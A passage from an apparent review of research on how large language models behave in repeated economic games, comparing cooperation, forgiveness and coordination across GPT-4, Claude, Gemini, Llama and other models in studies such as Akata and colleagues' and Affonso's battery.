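GPT-4 started by cooperating, and it kept cooperating with partners that never defected, even in the last round, when they could no longer retaliate. But when a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds.

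Akata and colleagues attribute GPT-4's strength in these games to its tendency to defect. This explains its two highest scores but not the whole table, since GPT-4 never defected against half of its partners. It earned more than 80 points only against the one-time defector and GPT-3.5, both of which mostly cooperated while GPT-4 mostly defected. GPT-3.5 earned 23 points in its game with GPT-4, so the pair earned 106 points in total, when steady cooperation would have given them 160.

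GPT-4 gets a higher score for refusing to forgive a partner that defects only once. It got 0 points in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90, while its partner got 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the defection at once, it would have earned 72 points and its partner 82. Forgiving would have raised the pair's total from 100 to 154 but lowered GPT-4's score from 90 to 72 per cent.

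If GPT-4 was playing correctly as a selfish player, its high scores reflect skill at earning points rather than a tendency to cooperate. A selfish player should defect throughout a game with a known last round, as Akata and colleagues acknowledge. When they told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which was the most profitable response. But selfish play doesn't fit GPT-4's other games very well, since it cooperated for ten rounds with a program that always cooperates.

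Under most changes to the prompt, GPT-4 still rarely cooperated after its partner had defected once. The researchers changed the order and the letters of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added cover stories. GPT-4 and the one-time defector cooperated with each other in at most 10 per cent of rounds, except in two of the versions that used coins.

Telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had a much larger effect. In the preprint, GPT-4 then began cooperating again in round 3. If it otherwise played as before and then cooperated to the end, each player would earn 74 points. GPT-4 would lose 16 points by forgiving, and the partner would gain 64. The model's willingness to forgive therefore depended heavily on whether it had reason to see a defection as a mistake. A cooperation rate alone would not reveal this, as with the beliefs discussed in the previous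 section.

Even with the same game and payoffs, GPT-4's cooperation rate ranged from 10 to 100 per cent depending on its partner. It always cooperated when playing against itself, so testing it only in self-play would have missed this variation.

Llama 2 and GPT-3 look even more cooperative. Neither ever defected, and both scored 0 points against the program that always defects. But both chose option J in every round of the battle of the sexes, whether J was their own favourite or their partner's, and J was the label for cooperation in the preprint's prisoner's dilemma transcripts. The simplest explanation is that these two models tended to pick J, or the option that came first in the prompt. Akata and colleagues left several smaller models out of the main experiments because those models chose the first option more than 95 per cent of the time. Affonso later included a battle of the sexes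 with the two options swapped, which can reveal this kind of habit.

### GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes

People who play the battle of the sexes repeatedly often end up taking turns. To test whether models would take turns too, Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternates between football and ballet, starting with the option the other player prefers. The program's choices don't depend on what its partner does, so the best response is to alternate with it.

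GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched the alternating program only half the time. It earned 50 points and the program earned 35, whereas each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had gone along with the alternation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's stubbornness had earned it extra points at its partner's expense, but here it lowered both players' scores.

GPT-4 insisted on its favourite option to the end, even though its partner never changed its pattern. Insisting could make sense as a bargaining tactic in the first few rounds, because a player earns 10 points a round once the partner gives in, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4 continued.

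The researchers then checked whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern by asking it to predict the program's next move as it played. Its predictions were right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was shown the same game as an outside observer. GPT-4 could evidently predict its partner's moves, but it did not use those predictions when choosing its own. Van Duijn and colleagues relate this to a broader "knowing-doing gap" in language models.

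GPT-4 still matched the alternating program exactly half the time under every combination of letters and units that the researchers tried. Telling it that it was in a cooking competition or working on a joint project did not improve the result. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs to make the other option GPT-4's preferred one, it chose that option every time.

GPT-4 gave way more often as the first player than as the second, however. As the first player, facing a program that always chose ballet, it gave way in six of the ten rounds. As the second player, facing a program that always chose football, it never gave way and earned nothing, when giving way would have earned it 70 points. The two situations are mirror images, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. It probably comes from the labels or their order in the prompt.

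When two copies of GPT-4 played battle of the sexes, they chose the same option in 60 per cent of rounds. That is somewhat better than the 48 per cent expected under the mixed equilibrium, but far below their result in the prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperated in every round. The comparison rests on very little data, because each of these results appears to come from a single ten-round game, given that the temperature was 0 and every rate is a multiple of 10 per cent.

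### Asking for a prediction first

GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but did not act on its predictions, so Akata and colleagues asked it to say what the other player would do and then choose its own move based on that. They call this "social chain-of-thought" prompting, after the common technique of asking a model to reason step by step before it answers.

With this prompt, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5. As the first player, it matched the alternating program in 80 per cent of rounds, up from 50, and its total rose from 50 points to 71. As the second player, it matched in only 30 per cent, worse than before, so predicting first did not fully solve the problem. The paper's text describes the improvement but not this drop, which appears only in its chart of all the pairings.

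Predicting first also didn't lead GPT-4 to take turns of its own accord. When two copies of GPT-4 both predicted first, they chose the same option in all ten rounds, but it was always the first player's favourite, so one copy earned 100 points and the other 70. A coordination rate alone would not distinguish this unequal result from alternation.

A theoretical result in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) helps explain what this kind of prompt can do. Kang considers players who predict the other's next move and choose the best reply to it, without thinking further ahead. If all players do this and learn to predict one another accurately, Kang proves, they eventually play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. In the battle of the sexes, the best reply is to match the predicted move, so prediction is enough to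 follow a partner who alternates. But either match is an equilibrium, so prediction doesn't determine whether two such players should take turns or settle on one option for good.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player that looks only one round ahead defects whatever it predicts the other player will do. One would therefore expect the predict-first prompt to help more in the battle of the sexes, where the best move depends on that prediction.

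The experiment with people broadly supports that. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants, each of whom played both games for ten rounds. The opponent was ordinary GPT-4 in half of the experiment and GPT-4 with the predict-first prompt in the other half. Participants believed that their opponent might be a person, though it never was.

In the battle of the sexes, participants scored higher against the version of GPT-4 that predicted first. The evidence was strong, as the data were about 81 times more probable if there was a difference than if there was none. The two players also matched their choices more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt made no detectable difference to participants' scores, but it slightly increased how often both players cooperated. This increase doesn't follow from Kang's argument about selfish players, and may mean that thinking about the partner also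 made GPT-4 a little more considerate. Participants were also more likely to think the predict-first version was human.

### Do newer models take turns?

Nobody seems to have published the alternating-partner test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether this failure persists. The closest later studies suggest that some models have become good at matching, but there is still little evidence of turn-taking.

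In *FAIRGAME*, the closest successor, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) present a software framework for running games between language models. In February 2025 they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o (GPT-4 in their list of models), Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B on both games. Their battle of the sexes has the same payoffs of 10 and 7. The models played ten rounds in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, making 72,000 decisions in all.

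By the end of the battle of the sexes, the four models coordinated at very different rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched its partner often from the first round and almost always by the last. GPT-4o and Mistral Large usually mismatched at first. By the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Mistral Large somewhat less well. Llama 3.1 405B improved a little but still mostly failed to coordinate in the final rounds.

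In the prisoner's dilemma, defection was more common overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B both became more cooperative as the rounds went on. This similarity did not extend to the battle of the sexes, where one was nearly perfect and the other mostly failed.

These results need careful interpretation because the researchers told every agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and the round-by-round figures average over all combinations. Coordination fell sharply when selfish agents were involved, as one would expect if both players insist on their favourite outcome. Llama's poor average may therefore reflect how it acts out a selfish role more than how it plays by default.

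The other reason is that Buscemi and colleagues measured matching, which they describe as cooperative behaviour, but not alternation. Claude's near-perfect record could come from taking turns or equally from the same agent giving way every time, as happened with the two predict-first copies of GPT-4. Both patterns give the pair 17 points a round.

Most follow-up work has studied other questions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends the framework to a prisoner's dilemma with scaled payoffs and to a game where several players contribute to a shared fund. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reuses Akata and colleagues' two games to test how well models predict human choices. GPT-4 could already predict its partner's choices in 2023, so accurate predictions would not show that a model acts on them.

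Letting models talk before they choose changes how they play repeated games. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four small open models in four repeated games with two players and two options. Without messages, the models switched options between one round and the next 63.8 per cent of the time. When they could send one sentence before play, the rate fell to 18.9 per cent.

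Stability of this sort is different from turn-taking and may even hinder it in the battle of the sexes. Two players who alternate perfectly switch after every round, so their switching rate is 100 per cent. A low rate suggests that each player has settled on one option. If those options match, the players coordinate, but the same player always gets the better deal. A high rate is evidence of turn-taking only if the two players switch in step.

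Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) provide the most direct recent count of turn-taking in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, though for a different kind of game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in a game where two agents shared a limited stock of resources over four rounds. Each agent had private projects that needed particular mixes of resources. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages before buying. If the two tried to buy more than the total supply, neither earned anything.

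When the two agents' goals conflict, the best joint plan may favour one of them, and taking turns is a natural way to share the gains. The agents rarely did this. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next in 16.3 per cent of cases, and the advantage alternated over all four rounds in only 2.2 per cent.

Those figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's results. The rates appear to include games in which the agents' goals were compatible, where there was little reason to take turns. In some games, one agent also lost its memory after each round, which makes it hard to track whose turn it is. The best plan was also much harder to find than in a game with two options.

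Even so, these newer models seem to have struggled for a similar reason to GPT-4 with the alternating program. They could have the relevant information and still fail to act on it together. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve on its own when it had all the information. In a further test with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, they showed both agents each other's projects from the start. The pair then exceeded the supply less often, but found the best joint plan no more reliably, at a rate of 50.0 per cent compared with 52.9 per cent before. Agents also agreed on a split in conversation and then bought something else.

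## Changing the payoffs step by step

The prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains why GPT-4 does well in one and badly in the other. Researchers can isolate the effect of the incentives by keeping the description of the game fixed and changing one payoff at a time. If a player follows a rule, they should be able to infer it from the payoffs at which the player's choices switch.

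### A map of 121 games

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at R = 10 and the payoff for mutual defection at P = 5. They varied S, the payoff for cooperating alone, from 0 to 10, and T, the payoff for defecting alone, from 5 to 15, in steps of one point. That makes 11 × 11 = 121 games, which fit on a square map called the payoff plane.

The lines T = 10 and S = 5 divide the map into quarters. A selfish player facing a cooperator does better by cooperating when T is below 10 and by defecting when T is above 10. A selfish player facing a defector does better by cooperating when S is above 5 and by defecting when S is below 5.

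| | T below 10 | T above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **S above 5** | Harmony game | Chicken (or snowdrift) |
| **S below 5** | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the harmony game, which is new here, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. It therefore poses no dilemma and is used to check whether players understand the payoffs. Each quarter contains 25 games, and the other 21 lie on the dividing lines. Neighbouring games can be almost identical. For example, with S at 4, raising T from 9 to 11 turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, with no other change needed in the instructions.

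### How people play across the map

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues set up tablets at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014 and recruited 541 visitors. Each person played 13 to 18 rounds, each with a new anonymous partner and a game chosen at random from the map. The two options appeared as colours, and points earned tickets in a lottery for shopping vouchers. Participants made 8,366 choices, or about 69 per game.

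People cooperated 29 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, 40 per cent in chicken, 46 per cent in the stag hunt and 80 per cent in the harmony game. Equilibrium play would have given 0, 50, 50 and 100 per cent. Over the whole map, people averaged 49 per cent and the equilibrium prediction averages 50, so comparing only the averages would miss these differences.

The researchers then described each person by their cooperation rates in the four quarters and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar rates, without specifying the types in advance. The algorithm found five groups, and the researchers worked out a rule for each. The last four columns show each rule applied to one example from each quarter.

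| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when | Harmony (T = 8, S = 7) | Stag hunt (T = 8, S = 2) | Chicken (T = 13, S = 7) | Prisoner's dilemma (T = 13, S = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | 20% | R > T | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Pessimist** | 21% | S > P | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| **Envious** | 30% | S ≥ T | defects | defects | defects | defects |
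| **Trustful** | 17% | always | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Undefined** | 12% | at random | half the time | half the time | half the time | half the time |

Optimists aim for the highest payoff. They cooperate in the stag hunt example, where the highest payoff is 10 points for mutual cooperation, and defect in the chicken example, where it is 13 points for defecting alone. Pessimists follow the maximin rule and avoid the worst payoff. They defect in the stag hunt, where the worst payoff is 2 points for cooperating alone, and cooperate in chicken, where it is 5 points for mutual defection.

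Optimists therefore look more cooperative than pessimists in the stag hunt and less cooperative in chicken, although each type follows the same rule in both games. Optimists, pessimists and the envious all defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so a score from that game alone mostly separates the trustful, a sixth of the population, from everyone else. Only the trustful and the undefined, who together make up 29 per cent of people, would cooperate at about the same rate in all four games.

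The envious rule follows from the gap between the two players' points. Switching from defection to cooperation changes a player's lead by S − T, whatever the partner does, so a player who cares only about being ahead should cooperate when S is above T and defect when it is below. In the harmony example, an envious player with a cooperative partner defects, taking 8 points instead of 10, because the partner then gets only 7.

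These rules can also be described using α, the weight on the partner's payoff, and a belief about what the partner will do. An optimist chooses like a selfish player (α = 0) who is sure the partner will cooperate, and a pessimist chooses like one who is sure the partner will defect. An envious player acts as if α were −1. A player with α = 1 who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect would cooperate in all 121 games, because its expected advantage from cooperating is always R − P, or 5 points.

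But the choices alone don't show that people think this way. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues suggest that optimists ignore the partner and aim for the largest number, which would produce the same choices.

### How firmly people follow the rules

If every participant had followed their type's rule exactly, cooperation rates would have been about 23 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, 44 in chicken, 43 in the stag hunt and 87 in the harmony game. The observed rates were within 7 percentage points of these.

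Individuals were much less predictable. The researchers' measure of risk aversion counts cooperating in chicken and defecting in the stag hunt, so a perfect pessimist would score 1 and a perfect optimist 0. The pessimists averaged 0.73 and the optimists 0.32, which means both groups went against their own rule in roughly three out of ten choices in these two games. This probably understates their inconsistency, because the algorithm had used the same choices to assign people to the groups.

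Each participant also made few choices, 15 on average or about three in each quarter of the map, so chance could easily have put someone in the wrong group. The evidence for the groups as a whole is stronger. When the researchers shuffled the choices among participants, the clear grouping disappeared, and when they removed up to 55 per cent of participants at random, five groups still gave the best fit. The boundary of the envious rule, a diagonal line through the harmony quarter, also showed up in the data even though the algorithm used only one average per quarter.

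### Three small models on the same map

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tests three open models on the same 121 games: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. These are small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. Each model played every game 20 times, each time as a single round with an anonymous player. The options were called A and B, and the researchers randomised which one meant cooperation.

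The table compares each model's map of cooperation rates with the human map and with equilibrium play. The gap is the square root of the average squared difference, in percentage points. A correlation of 1 would mean the two maps rise and fall together perfectly.

| | Average cooperation | Gap from people | Correlation with people | Gap from equilibrium | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
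| **Llama** | 40% | 18 | 0.89 | 30 | 0.77 |
| **Mistral** | 72% | 30 | 0.70 | 43 | 0.60 |
| **Qwen** | 57% | 25 | 0.79 | 19 | 0.93 |
| **People** | 48% | – | – | 31 | 0.78 |

Qwen played much as a selfish player would. Mistral cooperated a lot when T was at most 10 and less when T was higher, which is roughly the optimist's rule. Llama cooperated most when S was at least as large as T, as an envious player would, and least when T was above 10. Llama came closer to the human map than the other two models or the equilibrium prediction did.

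So each model's choices follow the payoffs in a recognisable pattern, and the pattern differs across the three models. The average rates don't show this. For example, Qwen's average is closer to the human average than to Mistral's, but its map is much closer to the equilibrium map than to the human one.

Llama's pattern of play resembles that of people as a group rather than that of a typical person. The human map is an average over optimists, pessimists and the rest, and hardly any of the Barcelona participants played like that average. Cera Palatsi and colleagues state clearly that they aimed to match the population, not to simulate individuals.

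### The same model, four different maps

Llama's map also depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its answers. They tried four methods:

- **One-letter answers.** Llama's choices looked almost random across the whole map.
- **An explanation first.** Llama wrote out its reasoning, and Qwen read the text and picked out the choice. Cooperation rose in the harmony game.
- **Guided steps.** The prompt told Llama to group the outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs. High cooperation appeared where S ≥ T, and low cooperation where T > R.
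- **A logic check.** Qwen also rejected answers with faulty arithmetic or reasoning, and Llama had to try again. The result was the human-like map in the table.

Anyone using only the first method would have concluded that Llama had no decision rule. The researchers argue that the later methods remove careless errors, much as attention checks do in surveys. This is plausible, since small models often reason better when they can write out their steps, and Qwen showed some pattern even with one-letter answers.

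But the researchers tried several versions of both the guided steps and the logic check, and kept the version of each that produced the most cooperation in games where S ≥ T. They did this because cooperation is the only sensible choice in those games. People also cooperate most there, so the close match in that part of the map is partly a result of the selection. Llama's lower cooperation when T is above 10 is better evidence, because the researchers did not select for it.

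In early trials, models often treated the games as contests and defected in harmony games to beat the other player, as envious people do. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions to tell the models that the difference in points had no effect on the prize. In some games, up to a quarter of the answers bypassed the logic check after repeated failures.

A fairer test would include only games not used in the tuning. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have prepared such a test. They have extended the range of S and T to 0–20, which gives 441 games, and publicly registered Llama's predictions for the 320 new ones before anyone has run them with people.

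### What single rounds leave out

A sweep over single rounds can show a player's decision rule, but not how the player responds to a partner's behaviour or whether two players can take turns. In 15 of the 25 chicken games on the map, S + T is above 20, so taking turns earns more than steady cooperation. With T = 15 and S = 8, for example, two players who took turns would each average 11.5 points a round instead of 10.

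The original map also contains no battle of the sexes, because mutual cooperation is always worth at least as much as S. The extended map includes games much like it. With T = 15 and S = 12, the players do best when one defects and the other cooperates, but each would rather be the defector. Llama mostly defects in this region when T is above S and mostly cooperates when S is above T. These rates imply that two copies of it would usually choose the same option and miss both good outcomes, though the researchers did not pair copies with each other.

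### Raising the cost of cooperation

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, varied the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and measured how the models responded to their partner. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than having it play a full game. They asked each question 50 times.

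Each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 10 + x for defecting alone and x for mutual defection. The researchers raised x from 0 to 10. Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up x points and the partner gains 10. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for every x from 1 to 9.

The advantage of this design over the usual payoffs is that, in a single round, a player with weight α on the partner's points should cooperate whenever α is above x/10, whatever it expects the partner to do. The x at which it stopped cooperating would therefore reveal its α. In the repeated game, a selfish player also has reasons to cooperate. If the partner never forgives a defection, a selfish player earns more points by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is above x/10. In both the single-round and repeated games, a higher x should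 mean less cooperation.

The table gives the number of times out of 50 that each model cooperated in the first round and after both players had defected.

| | First round, x = 1 | First round, x = 9 | After mutual defection, x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 46 | 5 | 36 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 48 | 47 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
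| **GPT-5** | 50 | 48 | 49 | 47 | 37 | 24 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 43 | 19 |

In the first round, only Gemini responded much to changes in x. The models differed far more in how often they tried to restore cooperation after mutual defection. At x = 1, GPT-4o did so almost as often as Claude and more often than Gemini. At x = 2, GPT-4o almost never did so, and Gemini did so more often. The ranking of two models on a measure of cooperation can therefore change even while the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

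Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the five models is fully consistent across their tasks. They call a model consistent if it adjusts sensibly to each change in the game, which is nearly the opposite of cooperating at a constant rate. They therefore count it against Claude that it gave identical answers at every x from 1 to 9.

Claude's policy becomes easier to exploit as x rises. Claude always defected after a partner had exploited it, then cooperated again after mutual defection. A partner that always defects would therefore alternate between 10 + x and x points, averaging 5 + x a round. When x is above 5, that is more than the 10 points a round it would get by cooperating. At x = 9, the partner would average 14 points a round and Claude 4.5.

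Llama's cooperation after being exploited rose and fell with no clear pattern, from 43 times out of 50 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 5 and 22 at x = 8. When the researchers paired the models for exactly ten rounds, with the more usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, where defecting earns extra points at no risk. At the same payoffs, raising the chance that the game would end after each round from 1 to 50 per cent cut Gemini's first-round cooperation from 49 to 10 out of 50 but did not change Claude's answers.

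Adding one sentence to the prompt could affect cooperation more than any of these changes in payoffs. When told to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o no longer cooperated in the first round, while GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated every time. Without that sentence, the models are told that the final reward is the total number of points but are given no explicit goal. Claude's steady cooperation may therefore depend more on its assumption about what the user wants than on any calculation about x.

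### Raising the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same number raises the stakes but doesn't change the game's structure. The thresholds for goodwill and belief stay the same, so a player who maximises any weighted sum of the two players' points should make the same choices as before.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Players in their prisoner's dilemma try to minimize penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, 0 for defecting alone and 10 for cooperating alone. They multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and ran 1,800 games of ten rounds in five languages. As in Buscemi and colleagues' experiments, the prompt made each player either cooperative or selfish.

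The researchers classified each player's ten choices by the standard strategy they most resembled. The share of players classified as "always defect" fell from about 39 per cent at the lowest stakes to 18 per cent at the highest. For GPT-4o it fell from 49 to 21 per cent, while for Mistral Large it barely changed.

Huynh and colleagues contrast this with an evolutionary model in which defectors make up about 97 per cent of the population at the highest stakes. The contrast is less striking than it sounds, because the rise in defection comes from the model's assumption about imitation. Players copy strategies that earn more, and they copy more reliably when the difference in earnings is larger, so multiplying the payoffs by 10 has the same effect as making players ten times as sensitive to them. Selfish players who reason backwards from a known last round would defect at all three levels of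 stakes.

The effect on the language models is also fairly small, with an association between stakes and strategy of 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the change came between the multipliers of 0.1 and 1, where the penalties in the prompt also change from decimals such as 0.2 and 0.6 to whole numbers, so the models may have been reacting partly to how the numbers looked. The round-by-round choices do not all show the same trend, since GPT-4o defected more as the game went on, especially at higher stakes.

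Three smaller open models, which played 30 rounds with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, did not become steadily more cooperative as the multiplier rose either. Their cooperation was highest at multipliers of 1 and 10, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3 8B's cooperation rate rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds, then fell partway back.

Together with the results on how much a player gives up by cooperating, this casts some doubt on the idea that these models apply a stable rule to the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 did not respond to a ninefold increase in what it gave up by cooperating, which should matter to almost any player. Claude 3.5 Haiku became roughly 25 percentage points more cooperative as the stakes rose, which should not matter to a player who only adds up points. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and set-ups differ. People also sometimes respond to stakes,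 and a model trained on human writing might have learned to do the same.

The language of the prompt affected the results about as much as the choice of model did. Among the three larger models, the "always defect" share ranged across models from 19 per cent for Claude to 32 per cent for GPT-4o, and across languages from 22 per cent in English to 30 per cent in Arabic. Among the smaller models, language mattered more than the choice of model, and the share ranged from about 10 per cent in Vietnamese to 34 per cent in Arabic.

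## Large batteries of games: many models, many payoff structures

A battery is a fixed set of games that every model plays, which lets researchers compare many models across very different games. A payoff sweep, by contrast, shows how a few models respond to small changes in one kind of game. In Affonso's battery, one of the largest, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. A trial is one complete game, usually of ten rounds.

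The prompts follow Akata and colleagues' format and include the total number of rounds. The options' letters and order are randomized to guard against a bias toward the first option.

| Category | Games | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | Four prisoner's dilemmas, three shared-fund games, three other group dilemmas | Share of cooperative choices |
| **Coordination** | Two battles of the sexes, two stag hunts, matching pennies, a focal-point game | Share of rounds in which the players' choices match |
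| **Risk** | Two chicken games, two games about sending signals or messages | Share of risky choices in chicken |
| **Trust** | Three games of sending money or favours and hoping for a return | Amount sent |
| **Negotiation** | Three bargaining games | Share demanded |
| **Fairness** | Three games of dividing money or punishing unfair divisions | Share offered |
| **Strategic depth** | Five games that reward thinking several steps ahead | Steps of reasoning |
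| **Competition** | Three auctions and a contest over several battlefields | Size of bids |

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are in three different categories, and the battle of the sexes is in the same category as the stag hunt. Most published results are averages over a whole category.

### Cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent

The supplement to Affonso's study shows that the highest and lowest cooperation rates in the opening figure, 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, are averages over all ten cooperation games, although the figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis the study cites.

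Even the four prisoner's dilemmas differ a lot. In all of them, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, but defecting against a cooperator gives between 4 and 7, depending on the game. A player that values its partner's points half as much as its own, and expects the partner to cooperate, would cooperate in the 4-point game and defect in the other three. In the 7-point game, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

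Affonso describes the range of cooperation rates as a 48-fold difference, a ratio that is so large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero. The corresponding defection rates are 98.5 and 28.5 per cent, which differ by a factor of about 3.5, still a very large gap.

### Trends across generations

Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each rate comes from more than 400 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the trends.

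But Affonso overstates the OpenAI trend. The paper's 33-fold decline in cooperation compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The decline is eightfold from Mini to Mini and tenfold from Nano to Nano. The paper also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That is impossible, because the defection rate starts at 50 per cent. It rises to 94 per cent.

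The larger models don't follow these trends. OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 per cent for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer's past trend is therefore not enough to predict how cooperative its next model will be.

### The last round

Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56 to 59 per cent of the time in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell almost as sharply, from 47 to 1.5 per cent.

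Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models build up trust and then exploit it, but acknowledges that the Claude models may simply not apply backward induction here. Tit-for-tat could also explain the behaviour of Opus 4.6, which cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. A player following that strategy would treat round 10 the same way as round 9, whatever it values.

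*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last, a cooperation rate of 90 per cent. Kimi's written reasoning grew more self-interested before the defection, according to another language model that rated its self-interest on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating was 34 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last.

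### Bargaining and trust

Affonso reports that how much models demanded in a bargaining game did not depend on how much they cooperated elsewhere. In this game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. If cooperativeness were a general trait, the more cooperative models would presumably have demanded less.

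The evidence that cooperation and demands are unrelated is thin. The four Claude models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time never played against other models, so the figures from games between models can't include them. The study also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent, in the lower part of the range, and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more. If anything, this suggests that models that cooperate more also demand less.

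Trust and cooperation go together at the extremes. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest trust score, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest, 0.66. But three developers have only one model each in the study, and among those three models, the more cooperative ones have lower trust scores.

| | Cooperation rate | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5 Flash** | 49.4% | 0.45 |
| **Ministral 14B** | 37.5% | 0.50 |
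| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 19.9% | 0.59 |

Three models can't establish a general pattern, but anyone choosing among them by cooperation rate would pick the least trusting one.

### Do models converge on coordination?

Affonso's main finding is that models have become alike in coordination and competition but differ widely in cooperation. Coordination rates range only from 62 to 85 per cent, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient calculated from the 25 published cooperation rates is about 0.5.

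The difference in cooperation is real, but the similarity in coordination may come largely from how the study measures it. The coordination rate is the share of rounds in which both players choose the same option, averaged over six games in which matching means different things. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt hare count as coordinated. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so two good players match half the time, and a higher rate means that one player is outwitting the other.

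An average over such games can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model matches its partners in 90 per cent of rounds in the battle of the sexes and 50 per cent in the stag hunt, and another does the reverse. If both match in half the rounds of matching pennies and every round of the focal-point game, both have an average coordination rate of 72.5 per cent.

Matching also depends on the partner, which makes models look more alike. Suppose a model picks option A with probability p and its partners pick A with probability q, independently. They match with probability

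pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + p(2q − 1).

If q is 0.5, every model matches half the time, whatever it picks. If q is 0.7, a model that always picks A matches 70 per cent of the time and one that never picks A matches 30 per cent, so a 100-point difference in the models' own choices becomes a 40-point difference in the coordination rate. Differences in cooperation rates don't shrink in this way, because those rates count only the model's own choices.

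So similar coordination rates don't show that models play the battle of the sexes or the stag hunt similarly. Buscemi and colleagues' four models played the battle of the sexes differently, with one matching almost perfectly and another mostly failing. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios based on that game, pairs matched 47 per cent of the time, below the lowest average in this battery.

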